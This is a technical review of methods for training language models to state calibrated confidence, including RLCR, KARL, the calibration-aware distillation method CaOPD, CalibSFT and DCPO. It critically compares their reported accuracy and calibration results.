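KARL produced more correct answers and fewer errors than R-Tuning. However, R-Tuning trains a model to imitate written targets, while KARL uses reinforcement learning, so the age of the labels is only one difference between them. A better test would compare KARL with a version of itself that keeps the knowledge boundary measured at the start of training.

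Gao and colleagues describe KARL as preserving accuracy, which is true relative to the initial model. But training the same model with the correctness reward raised its accuracy to 56.3%. Compared with that result, KARL produced 13.6 percentage points fewer correct answers and 27.0 points fewer errors. KARL also needs hard training questions. When the initial model already answered about 90% of the training questions correctly, the trained model refused only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

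### Confidence borrowed from a teacher

A correctness reward cannot teach a model a fact that it never produces, because there is never a correct answer to reinforce. On-policy distillation can, because it has the student model write a response and then moves the student's probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. In one form, called self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with a hint in its prompt, such as a worked solution.

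Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that if responses end with a confidence statement, the student copies the teacher's confidence too. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the solution in view. The teacher, which sees the solution, can correctly state 95%, but users will question the student without the solution, so the student's correct label is 30%. The copied label is wrong from the start because it describes the model under a different prompt.

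Let μ(x) be the student's success rate on question x, and μ_T(x, h) the teacher's when it also sees hint h. The student cannot reproduce μ_T, because it doesn't see h. Under squared error, its best guess is the average of μ_T over the hints used in training. Since trainers choose hints that help, this average is too high:

E[μ_T(x, h) − μ(x)] > 0.

Hints also narrow the range of responses that the teacher considers likely. If A is the response, then

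H(A | x, h) = H(A | x) − I(A; h | x),

where H is entropy and I is the information that the hint gives about the response. A student that imitates this narrower distribution may give the same answer more consistently than its own knowledge warrants. Any confidence estimate based on consistency would then be too high as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested two forms of self-distillation with two models on two tasks, answering chemistry questions and choosing software tools. Average confidence rose in all eight combinations, reaching 99.6% in one, but accuracy rose by more. The gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore shrank in every case, though most of it remained. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, it fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. These results don't support their conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

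### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Their method, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer and replaces its confidence with the student's measured success rate.

1. Sample K responses from the current student, showing it only the question, and compute the share that are correct.
2. Sample another response and overwrite its stated confidence with this share.
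3. Give the teacher its hint, but overwrite the confidence there too, which would otherwise usually be 1.0.
4. Compare the student's and teacher's probabilities at every token of the revised response and update the student.
5. Regularly load the latest weights into the system that generates the samples, so that new labels describe the current student.

The loss for one response is

Σ KL(student, given x ‖ teacher, given x and the revised hint),

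where the sum runs over the tokens and both models see the tokens written so far. The confidence comes last, so overwriting it in the response cannot affect the preceding reasoning. Step 3 probably does most of the work. The student learns to state 30% only if the teacher finds "0.3" likely, and the teacher finds it likely because the number appears in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tried K = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 samples. Accuracy hardly changed, but models trained with four or fewer samples stayed overconfident. Eight samples removed most of the overconfidence, and using more helped little. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to coarse labels, since a single sample can only give a label of 0 or 1.

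RLCR needs only one graded outcome per response because stating the average of many outcomes minimizes its squared penalty. The distillation loss instead favors the most common label, so with one sample per label (K = 1), a student that is right 70% of the time would probably learn to state 100% confidence. Using eight samples avoids that extreme but leaves sampling noise of about 18 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%.

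The extra computation CaOPD needs depends on the form of distillation. If the hints come from the student's own correct responses, training already samples a group of responses for each question, and CaOPD only adds the grading and counting. If the hints are written demonstrations, CaOPD requires K extra responses per question. Either way, users get a confidence statement from a single response.

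### How well did CaOPD work?

Each arrow in the table goes from the result for ordinary self-distillation to the result for CaOPD. The last column gives the Brier score, calculated from CaOPD's accuracy, that a model would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Hints | Model and task | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
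| Demonstrations | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.477 → 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Demonstrations | Qwen3-8B, tools | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.320 → 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations | Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.423 → 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Demonstrations | Olmo-3-7B, tools | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.303 → 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Own correct responses | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.177 → 0.134 | 0.158 |
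| Own correct responses | Qwen3-8B, tools | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.303 → 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Own correct responses | Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.281 → 0.210 | 0.230 |
| Own correct responses | Olmo-3-7B, tools | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.308 → 0.197 | 0.219 |

CaOPD improved both calibration measures in all eight comparisons and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. When the hints were the model's own correct responses, its Brier score was always better than giving every answer the same confidence would have achieved, but when the hints were demonstrations, it was worse in three of the four cases. The tests with demonstrations were also small. Their accuracies are consistent with test sets of 210 chemistry questions and 68 tool questions, so the rise from 67.6% to 70.6% on the tool questions would be a difference of two correct answers.

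Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on tools and then on chemistry. The calibration error on chemistry was 0.513 after ordinary self-distillation and 0.126 after CaOPD. They describe this as preventing "calibration forgetting", but chemistry was the task trained last, when CaOPD was still supplying fresh labels for it. To measure forgetting, they would have had to test the model on tools again.

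The benefit was smaller in the reverse order, with tools trained and tested last. Qwen's calibration error was 0.352 with ordinary self-distillation and 0.253 with CaOPD. Olmo's barely differed (0.294 and 0.285), and its Brier score was worse with CaOPD (0.331 against 0.294). Its average confidence was 42.7%, although it got 67.6% of the questions right.

In another test, CaOPD's benefits carried over only partly to tasks without new labels. After training on tools alone, Qwen's calibration error on chemistry was 0.599 with ordinary self-distillation and 0.358 with CaOPD. CaOPD improved the level of confidence but not the ranking, since a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in about 35% of pairs under both methods. In the other direction, from chemistry to tools, even the level hardly improved, with average confidence at 95.4% and accuracy at 64.7%.

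### Confidence values that never appear

Current labels don't help if the model never tries the right number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model samples. If the model states the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the update to its preference for that value is proportional to

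πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and J is the average over all the values the model might state. A value that appears once in a thousand responses therefore gets almost no reinforcement, even if it is the correct one.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a difficult set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR still raised average AUROC on eight mathematics sets from 0.719 to 0.824.

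The paper's remedy is to run CalibSFT, its supervised stage, before reinforcement learning. CalibSFT samples 50 responses per question and gives each one a confidence label halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, correct responses get a label of 70% and wrong ones get 20%, and the average label is still 40%. Training then draws equally from every label value to cover the whole range.

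With CalibSFT as preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general datasets. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. CalibSFT's labels go stale once reinforcement learning begins, but they only have to make the model use more of the confidence scale, because the later rewards can correct the confidence values.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid sampling the number at all. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and define confidence as

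c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

Training can use squared error to directly adjust a confidence value computed from token probabilities, so the model doesn't first have to write a better number. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR and similar methods effectively used fewer than ten confidence values, so right and wrong answers often received the same one. They report that their method improved accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. The drawback is that a system has to extract the value from the token probabilities and display it to users.

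### Does a confidence reward reduce accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewards for accuracy and calibration can conflict when a model is overconfident. Their proof assumes that right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more frequent raises average confidence when calibration requires lowering it. Their result concerns the next training step, while the proof by Damani and colleagues identifies the best policy under the combined reward. Both can hold, because a model can face conflicting pressures on the way to a policy that satisfies both goals.

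RLCR's formula suggests another possible cause. At a stated confidence of c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward, so the incentive to solve hard problems is weaker. (Algorithms that rescale rewards within each group can offset this.)

The measured loss of accuracy from RLCR varies widely. In the four comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, models trained with RLCR were between 3.8 and 8.7 points less accurate than models trained on correctness alone. Ma and colleagues found almost no difference on MATH-500, but on AIME 2024, a set of 30 much harder problems, the RLCR model scored 32.8% and the correctness-trained model scored 42.5%. The correctness-trained model scored 40.0% when they also asked it to state its confidence, so part of the difference came from the prompt.

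Other researchers found that RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Damani and colleagues measured losses of 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. In the experiments with CalibSFT, RLCR without the preparatory stage was 1.2 points more accurate on mathematics than correctness training. The papers that report large losses propose an alternative to RLCR, and differences in tuning may contribute to those losses.

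Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward, and the confidence tokens receive

−|c − [λg + (1 − λ)z]|,

where g is the share of correct answers in the current group of eight and λ sets its weight. Across five mathematics sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139. In the CalibSFT paper's comparison, however, DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR (64.7% against 65.3%) and ranked answers less well, although its calibration error was lower.

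DCPO's reward has a theoretical weakness, because absolute error is lowest at the median target rather than the mean. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With λ = 0.5, the targets are 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The mean target is 0.70, which is the correct confidence, but absolute error is lowest at 0.85. Fan and colleagues avoid this bias by using squared error with the same kind of mixed target. In practice the bias may be small. It should be strongest when the group share is left out of the target, but DCPO's calibration error was still only 0.138 in that case.

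### How long does a current label stay current?

An on-policy label describes the model at the moment of the update. Damani et al. and Gao et al. each went through their training questions once, so the confidence signal for a question seen early in the run came from an early version of the model and was never remeasured. To the extent that the model has memorized which questions deserve high confidence, what it learned early can be out of date by the end of the run. Comparing calibration on questions from early and late in training would show how much this matters.

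The closest available evidence is a comparison of DCPO with and without on-policy training. Without it, calibration error was 0.223 instead of 0.128, and accuracy was 56.3% instead of 60.8%. This supports training on current responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' age, because the responses were also off-policy.

Later training can undo the calibration if it omits the confidence target. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, training on correctness alone left confidence with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and raised the calibration error on other question sets from 0.40 to 0.46. Those runs started from an uncalibrated model, so they don't show how quickly good calibration would disappear. A developer who trains the model again would still need to keep the confidence target or refresh the labels afterward.
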